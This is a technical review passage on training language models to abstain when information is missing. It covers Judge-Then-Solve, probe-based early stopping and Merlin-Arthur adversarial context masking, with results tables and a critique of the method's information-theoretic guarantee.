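Liu and colleagues found that a model can notice that something is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to do this. They had a language model read the reasoning of two open reasoning models and record whether each had recognised that information was missing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised this in 45.3% of the insufficient cases but abstained in only 18.6%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%.

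The Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model first lists what the question supplies, checks for anything missing, and gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. For the contract question, it would list the defect, the fifteen days and the rule about writing, find no deadline to compare the fifteen days with, and abstain.

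A supervised stage with 1,091 examples teaches the layout. GRPO follows, on maths problems with and without a missing premise, and adds up four rewards:

- **Format:** 1 for following the layout.
- **Consistency:** 1 if the final reply agrees with the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.
- **Task:** 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention, −1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and 0 for any wrong answer. The model gets this part only if it has earned the first two.
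- **Length:** up to 0.1 either way, for failed replies only. It favours shorter replies where the model should have abstained and longer ones where it should have found the answer.

The model can earn the format and consistency points with either verdict, so these points leave the threshold at about (1 + p) / (2 + p). The "plain" baseline uses GRPO with the task reward alone, so it has the same threshold but no required verdict. Another baseline prompts the untrained model to check first whether it has all the necessary information. The test combines four parts of AbstentionBench, including MediQ, with maths problems that have missing premises.

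| Model and method | Recognised the gap | Abstained, insufficient | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, plain GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
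| Qwen3 30B, plain GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

Plain GRPO did no better than the prompt, which costs nothing to train. Judge-Then-Solve did better than both, and after it the models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they had recognised a gap. That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the layout ends the reasoning at the verdict and leaves little room for noticing a gap and then answering. The more useful question is how many gaps the model recognises at all. Judge-Then-Solve raised that share by 24 points over plain GRPO for DeepSeek. Qwen3 still missed 27% of the gaps, the same as with the prompt. (For plain GRPO on Qwen3, the paper's text gives a recognition rate of 77.8%, which conflicts with the 69.4% in its results.)

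Gu and colleagues also trained versions with a supervised stage and the length reward but no required verdict. Adding the verdict requirement to these versions raised abstention from 61.1% to 88.5% for DeepSeek, but only from 69.2% to 72.4% for Qwen3, whose over-abstention also rose from 1.6% to 5.3%. With two models and one training run for each version, it is hard to tell which result is typical.

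The supervised stage alone made the models too cautious. After it, DeepSeek abstained on 11.1% of the answerable questions and Qwen3 on 23.2%. GRPO without the length reward reduced these rates to 5.9% and 4.1% respectively, as expected, since its reward penalises wrongful abstention.

Judge-Then-Solve lowered the reported correct rate on answerable questions from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. The actual drop may be larger. In one ablation, Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the questions but had a correct rate of 89.0%, which is possible only if the rate excludes abstentions. If the rates above also exclude them, DeepSeek correctly answered about 80% of all answerable questions after training. The replies also became much shorter. On insufficient questions, their average length fell from over 2,600 tokens to about 350 for both models.

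### Abstaining partway through the reasoning

Judge-Then-Solve decides whether to abstain once, at the start, whereas *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain at any token. The model stops when the probability that its finished answer will be correct, given the reasoning so far, falls below the reward for abstaining. This rule is the first threshold formula with w = 0, applied at every step. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues prove that the rule never earns less reward on average than always finishing the answer, if the system knows this probability exactly.

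In practice, a small probe estimates it, and the model is left unchanged. The probe is trained on completed solutions, with every position in a solution given the same label, right or wrong. On hard competition problems, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the threshold made it abstain on 90% of them, it got 64% of the remaining tenth right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. That is only about 6 right answers per hundred problems, so this setting suits a system that can pass the problems it skips to a person or a stronger model.

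The rule also saves computation, because on average the system stops in the first half of a solution. But the probe was trained on attempts at solvable problems, where low confidence means the model is likely to make a mistake, so a missing clause may not lower its estimate. A model that checks the signed letter against the rule about writing makes no mistake in its reasoning, and the probe might not stop it.

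## Merlin-Arthur training: a helper and an adversary choose the context

Merlin-Arthur training builds contexts while the answering model, called Arthur, is learning, and uses Arthur's own probabilities to decide what to hide. Two procedures hide parts of the context: Merlin is designed to keep the decisive evidence, and Morgana is designed to hide it. Arthur should answer when given Merlin's context and abstain when given Morgana's. The prompt doesn't indicate which procedure prepared the context.

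Two measures describe how well Arthur does:

- **Completeness** is how often Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's context.
- **Soundness** is how often Arthur avoids a wrong answer on Morgana's context. A right answer and an abstention both count as success, although a stricter version counts only abstention.

### From interactive proofs to image classifiers

The names come from interactive proofs, which complexity theorists began studying in the mid-1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The method is useful only if the prover can convince the verifier of true claims (completeness) and no prover can convince it of false ones (soundness).

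Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Merlin and Morgana each pick a small part of an image and send it to Arthur, which names a class or replies "Don't know!" Merlin's choice is meant to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana's to a wrong one.

Their purpose was to explain a classifier's decisions. If Arthur can classify an image from a few pixels, those pixels ought to be the reason for the decision. Earlier researchers had built such systems with a helper and no adversary, and it turned out that the helper and the classifier can settle on a code. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky appear equally often in both classes:

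1. Merlin sends a patch of sea whenever the picture shows a boat and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur learns the code and classifies every picture correctly, even though neither patch contains a boat or an island.
2. Morgana uses the same code in reverse. Given a picture of a boat, it sends the sky, and Arthur answers "island".
3. Arthur learns to reply "Don't know!" to both patches. It can't tell who sent them, so it gives Merlin the same reply.
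4. Merlin can now get a right answer only by sending something that appears in one class and not the other, such as part of the boat.

High accuracy on Merlin's selections is therefore no evidence that the selections are informative. Arthur also has to resist Morgana's.

Wäldchen and colleagues produced the same kind of code in an experiment with census data. They trained the three players to accept only men, let Merlin send a single feature of each person, and penalised Merlin for sending the person's sex. With no weight on soundness, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur worked out the sex from which feature arrived. When the researchers weighted Morgana's loss heavily enough to get at least 90% soundness, Merlin sent the sex itself despite the penalty. A much larger penalty stopped Merlin from sending it, but accuracy dropped to 45%, about what guessing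 would give.

They removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data beforehand, because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could have used them instead. An adversary can break a code that Merlin creates by choosing what to send, but not a correlation already in the data. If every contract with a certain arbitration clause also had a ten-day deadline, the clause would be real evidence of the deadline in that archive, and Morgana couldn't find a counterexample.

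Parcalabescu sees the same problem in retrieved documents. A supplier's contracts may always have the deadline clause next to the same headings and the same rule about writing. A model trained only on whole documents can rely on this surrounding text instead of the clause, because it never sees one without the other. Training it on the same contract with and without the clause breaks this link, as matched pairs do.

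### How Merlin and Morgana choose what to hide

Parcalabescu developed the language-model version with Björn Deiseroth, Max Henning Höth and Kristian Kersting, in a paper of December 2025 that they revised in January 2026. Only Arthur has parameters to train. Merlin and Morgana are fixed rules that need nothing beyond the question, its context and the right answer:

1. Split the context into N units, which can be sentences or single tokens.
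2. Hide one unit i and leave the rest visible. Read Arthur's probability of the right answer, tᵢ, and of abstaining, rᵢ. Do this for every unit.
3. For Merlin's context, hide the 60% of units with the highest tᵢ. These are the units that Arthur does best without.
4. For Morgana's context, hide the 60% with the highest 1 − tᵢ − rᵢ, which is the probability of a wrong answer once that unit is gone.

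Ideally each player would try every possible selection, but N units allow 2ᴺ selections, which is more than a trillion for a document of forty sentences. Hiding one sentence at a time instead takes forty passes.

The hiding uses AtMan (short for "attention manipulation"), a method that Aleph Alpha published in 2023 to show which parts of an input a model relies on. In a transformer, each token collects information from the tokens before it through attention, which computes

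softmax(QKᵀ/√d + C + H) · V.

The product QKᵀ/√d scores how relevant each token is to each other token, and the softmax turns these scores into weights for averaging the information in V. C is the usual mask that stops a token from attending to later ones. AtMan adds H, which is −∞ in the columns of the hidden tokens and 0 everywhere else. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so nothing from the hidden tokens reaches the answer.

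The hidden words stay in the input at their old positions, and no placeholder marks them. Merlin and Morgana also hide the same share of the text, and Arthur is supposed to answer when given Merlin's context, so it can't learn to abstain whenever it detects gaps. Replacing the hidden text with "…" instead of using AtMan led to similar training results.

Choosing which tokens to mask takes much longer than choosing which sentences to mask. On SQuAD 2.0, an ordinary fine-tuning step took 6 seconds for the smallest model and 13 for the largest. Choosing the masks added 3 to 8 seconds per step for sentences and 22 to 68 for tokens. Sentence and token masks led to similar accuracy, completeness and soundness, so there is little reason to mask at the token level.

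### The supplier contract as a training example

Suppose the contract has five sentences. With all five visible, Arthur assigns a probability of 0.70 to the right answer ("no"), 0.05 to abstaining, and 0.25 to wrong answers. The table shows how these probabilities change when one sentence is removed. All the probabilities are invented.

| Hidden sentence | "No" | Abstain | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
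| Notice within ten working days | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Notice in writing | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Payment within thirty days | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Place of delivery | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Court for disputes | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Merlin and Morgana each hide three of the five sentences, or sixty per cent. Merlin hides the three with the highest probability of "no", which are the rules on writing, payment and delivery, and leaves the deadline and the court clause. Morgana hides the three with the highest probability of a wrong answer, which are the deadline, the court clause and the place of delivery. That leaves the rule about writing, which the signed letter satisfies, and a thirty-day payment term that a careless reader could mistake for the deadline.

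Nobody had to mark the deadline clause as the evidence. It stands out because Arthur's answer depends on it, which also means that the method works only as well as that signal:

- **The contract repeats the deadline.** If a summary on the first page also gives the ten days, hiding either sentence alone barely changes Arthur's answer. Neither one stands out, so Morgana may leave one visible and Merlin may hide both.
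- **Arthur remembers the deadline.** If the contract is a standard form from pre-training, "no" stays near 0.70 whatever disappears. The ranking is then mostly noise, and if Morgana in effect picks three sentences of five at random, the deadline survives 40% of the time.
- **The evidence is long.** If the answer depends on three of the five sentences, Merlin can keep only two.

Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search over all selections. This is reassuring on average, but the first problem comes from testing sentences one at a time, and it may be worse in contracts, which repeat information more than encyclopedia paragraphs do.

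### The three-part loss

Arthur then trains on three versions of the context: the original c, Merlin's c_Me and Morgana's c_Mo. In the January revision the loss is

L = 0.25 · L_orig + 0.5 · L_Me + 0.25 · L_Mo.

The December version gave all three terms the same weight. The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, with the right answer as the target. (If the dataset itself labels a question unanswerable, the "right answer" is an abstention.) Morgana's term averages two losses:

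L_Mo = ½ · [−log t − log r],

where t is the probability of the right answer on Morgana's context and r the probability of abstaining.

Continuing the invented example, suppose Arthur assigns "no" a probability of 0.70 on the full contract and 0.85 on Merlin's version. On Morgana's version, the probabilities are 0.15 for "no", 0.10 for abstaining and 0.75 for "yes". The three losses are 0.36, 0.16 and 2.10, and the weighted total is about 0.70. Morgana's context has a quarter of the weight but contributes three quarters of the loss, so most of the correction applies to the context on which Arthur guesses.

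The weights control how cautious Arthur becomes. Increasing the weight on Morgana's term penalizes unsupported answers more heavily, while increasing the other two penalizes over-abstention. Wäldchen and colleagues gave Morgana's loss more weight than Merlin's when they wanted to ensure good soundness, whereas the January weights favor Merlin's loss. As in other supervised training, the weights should matter most on contexts where Arthur can't tell whether the evidence is there.

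### What Morgana's term rewards

A model that abstains confidently on Morgana's context does what the method is for, yet the averaged loss penalises it. Take replies of one token each. Since t and r can't add up to more than 1, the loss is lowest when both are one half, where it equals log 2, or 0.69. If Arthur abstains with probability 0.99, at most 0.01 is left for the right answer, and the loss is at least

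½ · (−log 0.99 − log 0.01) ≈ 2.31.

A model that assigns 80% probability to the wrong answer "yes" and 10% each to "no" and to abstaining has a loss of 2.30. The averaged loss therefore penalizes an almost certain abstention and a probable hallucination equally.

Wäldchen and colleagues used a different loss for their images, −log(t + r), which depends only on the total probability of the two acceptable replies, not on how Arthur divides it between them. The table compares both losses with a third, −log r, which rewards only abstention.

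| Abstain | "No" | "Yes" | Averaged loss | Total-probability loss | Abstention-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 2.31 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 2.31 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.04 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.30 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

Parcalabescu and colleagues accept the right answer as well as abstention because some of Morgana's contexts still contain enough evidence. This happens particularly late in training, when Arthur has become harder to mislead and Morgana's choices look more like random guesses. If abstention were the only target, Arthur might learn to abstain whenever some text is missing, which would raise soundness but lower completeness.

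That is a good argument against the abstention-only loss, but it supports the total-probability loss at least as well. If either reply is acceptable, the model should incur no penalty for confidently choosing one. The best argument for averaging is probably practical, because the total-probability loss mostly reinforces whichever acceptable reply is already more likely, so a model that almost never abstains might be slow to start abstaining. Averaging raises the probability of abstaining from the first training step.

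Averaging also does less harm than the table suggests, at least when Arthur outputs its most probable reply. Suppose Arthur recognises that the evidence is gone and can't work out the answer. It gives abstention a probability r and spreads the remaining 1 − r over possible answers. Whatever the spread, the part of the loss that depends on r is

−½ log r − ½ log(1 − r),

which is lowest at r = ½. On a yes/no question the other half might divide into 25% for "yes" and 25% for "no", so abstaining is still the most probable reply. With dozens of possible names as answers, it wins by a wide margin.

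The margin disappears in two situations. The first is when Arthur has memorized the answer. If its confidence in that answer is 100%, the loss makes answering and abstaining equally probable, and small influences determine which one it outputs. The second is when Arthur can't determine whether the evidence is missing. If it estimates an 80% chance that the context came from Morgana, the best abstention probability r is only 0.4. A guess it rates 70% likely to be right then gets a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so Arthur guesses instead of abstaining. A system that samples its replies would do even worse, since it would answer about half the time even when Arthur detects with full confidence that the evidence is missing.

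The averaged loss therefore suits the looser measure of soundness, which counts a correct answer recalled from memory as a success. Parcalabescu's later article uses the stricter measure, which accepts only abstention, because language models memorise benchmarks.

The stricter rule brings back the labelling problem that the average was meant to avoid. The paper treats abstaining as the right reply to every context Morgana builds, but this is not always so, for reasons given in its appendix. Using an automatic rater to check each of Morgana's contexts for leftover evidence would reduce the number of wrong labels but require some extra computation.

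### The GRPO form

Parcalabescu also describes a reinforcement learning version. Merlin and Morgana work as before, but Arthur now writes several replies to each of the three contexts. A reply to the original context or to Merlin's earns a reward if it is correct, and a reply to Morgana's earns one if it abstains. GRPO then reinforces the replies that scored above the average for their context. The developer needs no reward model and no labels for missing evidence, because the origin of the context determines whether a correct answer or an abstention is rewarded.

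This version has no averaged target, so a confident abstention on Morgana's context gets the full reward. But the description mentions no penalty for abstaining on a sufficient context, and rewards without such a penalty encourage over-abstention on hard questions. Suppose the three contexts have equal weight and every success is worth 1. As long as Arthur can't tell the contexts apart, always abstaining earns 1/3 on average and always answering earns 2q/3, where q is its accuracy on the original context and on Merlin's. Abstaining is then better if q is below 50%. This could matter from the start of training, because the article gives a model's accuracy before training as around 40%. Lowering Morgana's share of the weight from a third to a quarter would lower the threshold to 33%.

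Because GRPO compares replies within a group, it pushes Arthur further towards abstaining on hard questions. If Arthur never finds the right answer to a question, all its replies on the sufficient contexts earn 0, whether they are wrong answers or abstentions, and Arthur learns nothing from those groups. On Morgana's version of the same question, abstentions earn 1, so Arthur learns to abstain. A developer could counter this by subtracting a point for abstaining on the first two contexts, like the penalty that Liang and colleagues tested. Always abstaining would then earn −1/3 on average, less than always answering would earn at any accuracy.

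### Benchmark results

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested the supervised version on three small models (Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B) and three datasets (SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA). They trained for around 200 steps with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of added ones. They compared the results with those of the same model without further training and with ordinary fine-tuning on the original contexts. They gave every model the same prompt, with an instruction to reply "Reject" if the context didn't contain the answer, so prompt differences can't explain the results.

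The researchers' main figures are conditional, covering only questions Arthur gets right with the full context. This separates failures to notice missing evidence from failures on questions that were too hard anyway. They also use conditional completeness and soundness to derive a lower bound on how much information the selected text carries about the answer.

The largest effect was on HotpotQA. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three models had a conditional soundness of 24% to 28%, so they gave wrong answers on roughly three quarters of Morgana's contexts. After Merlin-Arthur training, conditional soundness was 90% to 92%, and accuracy on the original contexts stayed about the same. Measuring completeness alone would have missed the problem, because a model that answers everything can still be right whenever Merlin supplies the evidence.

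HotpotQA is also the dataset that most favors Merlin-Arthur training in this comparison. It has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning on it never trains the model to abstain. In the studies by Joren and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, such training removed abstention altogether. Merlin-Arthur training gives abstention an effective weight of 12.5% on HotpotQA (half of Morgana's 25%), and that was enough for a gain of more than 60 points. But the result mainly shows that training with some examples of missing evidence is far better than training with none.

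The other two datasets contain questions labelled unanswerable, so the comparison model also learns to abstain there, and the advantage is smaller or absent. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, conditional soundness was 92% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after Merlin-Arthur training, an exception to the improvement the paper's abstract reports across datasets and models. The averaged loss may partly explain this. In ordinary fine-tuning, abstention is the only correct reply to an unanswerable question, but Morgana's contexts add cases where half of the target is an answer that Arthur may have to guess.

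The HotpotQA experiment lacks a baseline trained on contexts from which a simple program has deleted text, either at random or at the marked evidence sentences. Without one, it is unclear from the HotpotQA result how much the adversary adds beyond the effect of training on insufficient contexts. Li and colleagues reached near-zero rates of unsupported answers with contexts fixed in advance, though this was on complete retrieval failures, which are easier to recognise.

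Soundness is also an imperfect measure of progress because Morgana builds each test context against the model being tested, so the ordinary model and the Merlin-Arthur model face different contexts. Before training, Morgana reliably removed the answer. After training, it did so less reliably, and with token-level masks the answer sometimes survived more often than before. A trained Arthur can then score a success by reading an answer that Morgana failed to hide. This is legitimate, but it isn't abstention, so part of the rise in soundness may come from easier contexts. Testing all the models on the same masked contexts would show how large that part is.

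Another result from the same paper is better evidence that Arthur learned to abstain. The researchers varied how much of the context Morgana hides, from none to all of it. In the untrained models, the probability of the right answer fell as the evidence disappeared but rose again when no context was left, because the models went back to answering from memory. After Merlin-Arthur training, this rise disappeared. Arthur had trained only on full contexts and contexts with 60% hidden, so what it learned about missing evidence evidently carried over to empty contexts. However, an empty context is the easiest kind of missing evidence to detect.

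The researchers also used AtMan to examine which sentences Arthur relied on. In one HotpotQA example whose answer needed two sentences, it showed the untrained model relying on neither, the model with ordinary fine-tuning on one, and the Merlin-Arthur model on both. This is only an illustration, because a single example may be unrepresentative and AtMan also chose the masks in training.

### Later runs on five benchmarks

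Parcalabescu's article adds a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two more multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. It describes these runs as part of the paper, but the January revision doesn't include them. Across the five datasets, wrong answers on insufficient contexts fell by up to 35 percentage points compared with the untrained models and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the original contexts matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. The trained models also abstained on 2WikiMultihopQA, which, like HotpotQA, has no questions labelled unanswerable.

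The paper and the article give quite different sizes for the effect:

| Account | Compared with the untrained model | Compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, December 2025: fall in wrong answers | 40 to 70 points | 10 to 25 points |
| Paper, January 2026: rise in conditional soundness on HotpotQA | – | more than 60 points |
| Article: fall in wrong answers | up to 35 points | 18 to 20 points |

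The datasets, the weights and the definition of success changed between these accounts, so we can't tell from the rows whether the method got better or worse. The HotpotQA gain is the hardest to reconcile with the article's 18 to 20 points. The article reports that soundness under ordinary fine-tuning drops to around a third when the training set has no unanswerable questions, which is close to the paper's HotpotQA figure, so the smaller range may describe training sets that include such questions. If so, that range is the better estimate for a developer who already has examples of missing evidence. The HotpotQA gain is closer to what a company could expect if its archive has questions and answers but no one has marked which questions the documents don't answer.

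## What the Merlin-Arthur guarantee proves

Merlin-Arthur training has a mathematical guarantee that uses completeness and soundness, two percentages measurable on a test set, to calculate a minimum amount of information that Merlin's selected text carries about the right answer. Parcalabescu's article converts this minimum into a "grounding score", which it describes as the share of the answer that provably came from the document. The theorem proves something narrower, and the score also depends on assumptions about Morgana and the data that have only limited evidence behind them when the method is applied to documents.

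### Entropy, information and precision

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an event has two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A certain event has an entropy of 0 bits, and an event with a 90% chance has 0.47 bits.

Suppose an archive holds many case files about defective deliveries. Each file contains the facts of the case and the supplier contract, and in half of the files the notice was late. Before anyone opens a file, the uncertainty about "Is the notice in time?" is 1 bit. Reading part of the file may reduce it, and the average size of that reduction is the mutual information between the text and the answer. For any piece of text, the reduction depends on which files contain it:

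- The rule about writing appears in every file, and half of those are late. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the rule carries no information.
- The fifteen days and the ten-day deadline appear together only in files where the notice was late. No uncertainty remains, so they carry 1 bit.
- If nine in ten of the files with a certain sentence are late, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the sentence carries 0.53.

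Wäldchen and colleagues express this through precision. Merlin selects text from a random file, and a second file is drawn at random from all those that contain the same text. The average precision, Pr, is the probability that the two files have the same right answer. If the two possible answers are equally common, Merlin's selections carry at least 1 − H(Pr) bits on average.

| Average precision | Remaining uncertainty, at most | Information, at least |
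|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers can rarely measure precision directly, because a passage long enough to settle a question will probably appear in only one document of the test set, with no second document to compare it to. Wäldchen and colleagues instead derive a minimum precision from how well Arthur does against Merlin and Morgana.

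### The theorem for a perfect adversary

Say that Arthur fails on a file if it doesn't answer correctly from Merlin's selection, or if it gives the wrong answer from Morgana's. Let ε be the share of files on which the best possible Arthur fails against the best possible Morgana. The min-max theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues states that one can remove at most a share ε of the files so that Merlin's selections have a precision of 1 on the rest. The proof is short:

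1. Remove every file on which this Arthur fails.
2. Suppose that two of the remaining files have opposite answers, one late and one in time, and that both contain the text Merlin selects from the late one.
3. Arthur answers "late" when it sees that text, because otherwise it would have failed on the late file.
4. Morgana can select the same text from the file where the notice was in time. Arthur can't tell who selected it, so it answers "late" again, which is wrong.
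5. A perfect Morgana finds every such opportunity, so step 1 has already removed the second file. No such pair can remain.

The theorem holds however badly Merlin selects, but it requires Morgana to be perfect, which generally means trying every selection. That is feasible for the census data, where choosing seven of 14 features gives 3,432 combinations, but not for a document of forty sentences.

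### Fish and fruit

The theorem covers only the files that remain after the removal. For the whole archive, precision can be much lower than 1 − ε, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with an invented set of 14 pictures:

- The first class has six pictures of a single fish, each fish different, and one picture of six fruits.
- The second class has six pictures of a single fruit, again all different, and one picture of all six fish.

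Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for the 12 pictures with a single object and fails for the two crowded ones, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or 86%. But each fish appears in exactly two pictures, once alone in the first class and once in the crowd in the second, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class. The precision of Merlin's selections is therefore 0.5, no better than chance.

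Morgana can exploit the code only in the two crowded pictures, so it rarely succeeds. If we add fish and fruit until there are 99 of each, completeness and soundness rise to 99%, but precision stays at 0.5.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with κ (kappa). In the second class, every picture that contains any fish contains all of them, so a given fish appears in 100% of those pictures. In the first class, a given fish appears in one sixth of the pictures that contain any fish. The ratio is 6, and κ is the largest average ratio of this kind over all sets of features and both classes. In an archive, a framework agreement that lists every notice period the company has ever used could correspond to the picture that contains all the fish.

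### The bound for imperfect players

The second theorem covers all the data and allows all three players to make mistakes. Let c be the completeness error, the share of cases in which Arthur doesn't answer correctly from Merlin's text, and let s be the soundness error, the share in which Morgana gets a wrong answer. For each error, use the class where it is higher. Then

Pr ≥ 1 − c − (κ/α) · s / (1 − c + (κ/αB) · s).

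B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. α (alpha) measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. Some files where the notice was in time contain a piece of text that Merlin uses to get Arthur to answer "late", so Morgana has a chance to get the same answer there. α is Morgana's success rate on those files divided by Merlin's success rate on the late files that contain such a piece. As with the errors, the value for the worse class is used.

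Morgana therefore doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to find misleading text about as often as Merlin finds convincing text.

Parcalabescu and colleagues set κ, α and B to about 1, which leaves

Pr ≥ 1 − c − s / (1 − c + s).

When the two errors both equal c, the lower bound on precision is 1 − 2c. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, precision is at least 0.8, and the text Merlin selects carries at least 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits.

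That looks low for a system that passes both tests nine times out of ten, so the paper also divides it by an estimate of how much information the model's answers carry in total. The result is the Explained Information Fraction:

EIF = (1 − H(Pr)) / (1 − H(C)),

where C is the model's accuracy on the full context. At 90% accuracy the denominator is 0.53 bits, and the fraction is 0.28 / 0.53 = 0.52.

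Parcalabescu's article acknowledges that dividing by accuracy can give a less accurate model a higher score from the same evidence. If accuracy falls to 70% and the other two measures stay at 90%, the score rises to 2.3, even though it is meant to be a share and should not exceed 1. The paper's main scores therefore cover only the questions that the model answers correctly with the full context. Accuracy on those questions is 100% by construction, so the denominator is 1 bit and the score is 1 − H(Pr). These scores exclude the remaining questions, which made up 43% of the total for Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA after Merlin-Arthur training.

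### A weak adversary makes the score too high

The simplified formula is only as reliable as its assumptions about κ and α. In the table below, the ratio κ/α varies while completeness and soundness stay at 90% and the classes stay balanced.

| κ/α | Precision, at least | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 |

If κ is 1 and Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, α is 0.5 and the theorem guarantees only 0.14 bits for the same measurements. Assuming that α is 1 would wrongly double the guarantee to 0.28 bits.

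A weak Morgana inflates the score, because each successful attack that Morgana misses counts as a success for Arthur and raises measured soundness. Parcalabescu's article claims the opposite: "A weak Morgana does not make the number wrong, only pessimistic." It reasons that whatever Morgana misses makes the bound more conservative. But if Merlin uses the code of sea for boats and sky for islands, and Morgana only ever sends blank patches, Arthur gets 100% on both measures. The simplified formula then certifies a full bit of information, even though the patches carry none.

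The article's statement is true of a weak Merlin. If Merlin picks poor evidence, completeness and the score both drop, but the score is still a valid minimum. Wäldchen and colleagues saw this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When Merlin was a trained network and Morgana could search for the best attack on each test image, their bound was lower than it needed to be.

Parcalabescu and colleagues assume that α is close to 1 for documents because Merlin and Morgana use the same AtMan procedure. They report that AtMan's picks closely agree with those of an exhaustive search, which supports the assumption but doesn't give a value for α, because α depends on how often each player's text convinces Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues also expect a high α when Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's, but they give a counterexample in which Merlin sends a few pixels whose values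 add up to a certain number. These pixels are easy to find in a nearly empty image, but finding the same pixels in a crowded image of the other class means solving a problem with no known fast solution. In a text version, two decisive sentences might be among hundreds of similar ones.

A more ordinary reason for doubt is that when a contract gives the deadline twice, Morgana may hide only one of the two sentences. Arthur's correct answer then counts towards soundness, although a better Morgana would have hidden both and might have led Arthur to a wrong answer. Even if Morgana's results closely match those of an exhaustive search overall, they could still differ in cases like this. Researchers could test for such cases directly on short contracts, since there are only 210 ways for Morgana to keep four sentences out of ten.

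### How large is the correlation factor?

The assumption about κ is harder to test. Wäldchen and colleagues report that they can't currently confirm whether a dataset has a small κ. Their only general upper bound on κ is the number of different selections one data point allows. If Merlin keeps sixteen sentences from a forty-sentence document, the bound is about 63 billion, which is too large to be useful.

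The original assumption is only that κ and α are O(1), meaning that both stay within fixed limits. Parcalabescu and colleagues cite it as κ ≈ 1, which is a stronger assumption. A κ of 6 would satisfy the original assumption but reduce the guarantee in the last table to zero. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, setting κ to 1 gives a guarantee of 0.86 bits, although the true figure is zero. The full formula with κ = 99 gives a precision of at least 0.49, just below the true 0.5.

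Parcalabescu and colleagues argue that a strong asymmetry would appear only in malformed data, which developers can filter out, and that taking thousands of random samples makes the asymmetry negligible. The sampling argument is unconvincing because a random sample of an asymmetric archive is asymmetric too.

Wäldchen and colleagues have better reasons for optimism. Any code that Merlin and Arthur learn on the training data would also have to work on new data, which rules out many intricate codes. They also conjecture that if κ is hard to compute for a dataset, Merlin will find it hard to select features that exploit it. To check their bound on MNIST, they trained Arthur to separate 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s, searched the dataset for other images that contained Merlin's selected pixels, and estimated the precision from those images. Over ten training runs, the bound always stayed below the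 estimate. This is encouraging, but it covers only two pairs of digits, and Parcalabescu and colleagues report no such check for text.

### Free text and the two classes

Both theorems also require every data point to belong to one of two classes, and the simplified formula assumes that the classes are equally common. The question "Is the notice in time?" meets both conditions if about half of the notices are late. Most benchmark questions ask for a name, a date or a phrase, so Parcalabescu and colleagues treat the right answer as one class and every other answer as the second.

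Using "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes sorts Arthur's answers, but the theorem needs classes of questions. In the archive, some files are late and others are in time, and the relevant information is which kind a given file is. Every question, however, belongs to the "correct" class, because each has a right answer. The class is therefore known before anyone reads the context, so the context can't add any information about it. The paper suggests balancing the classes by sampling the test set, but sampling can't balance them because the "incorrect" class is empty.

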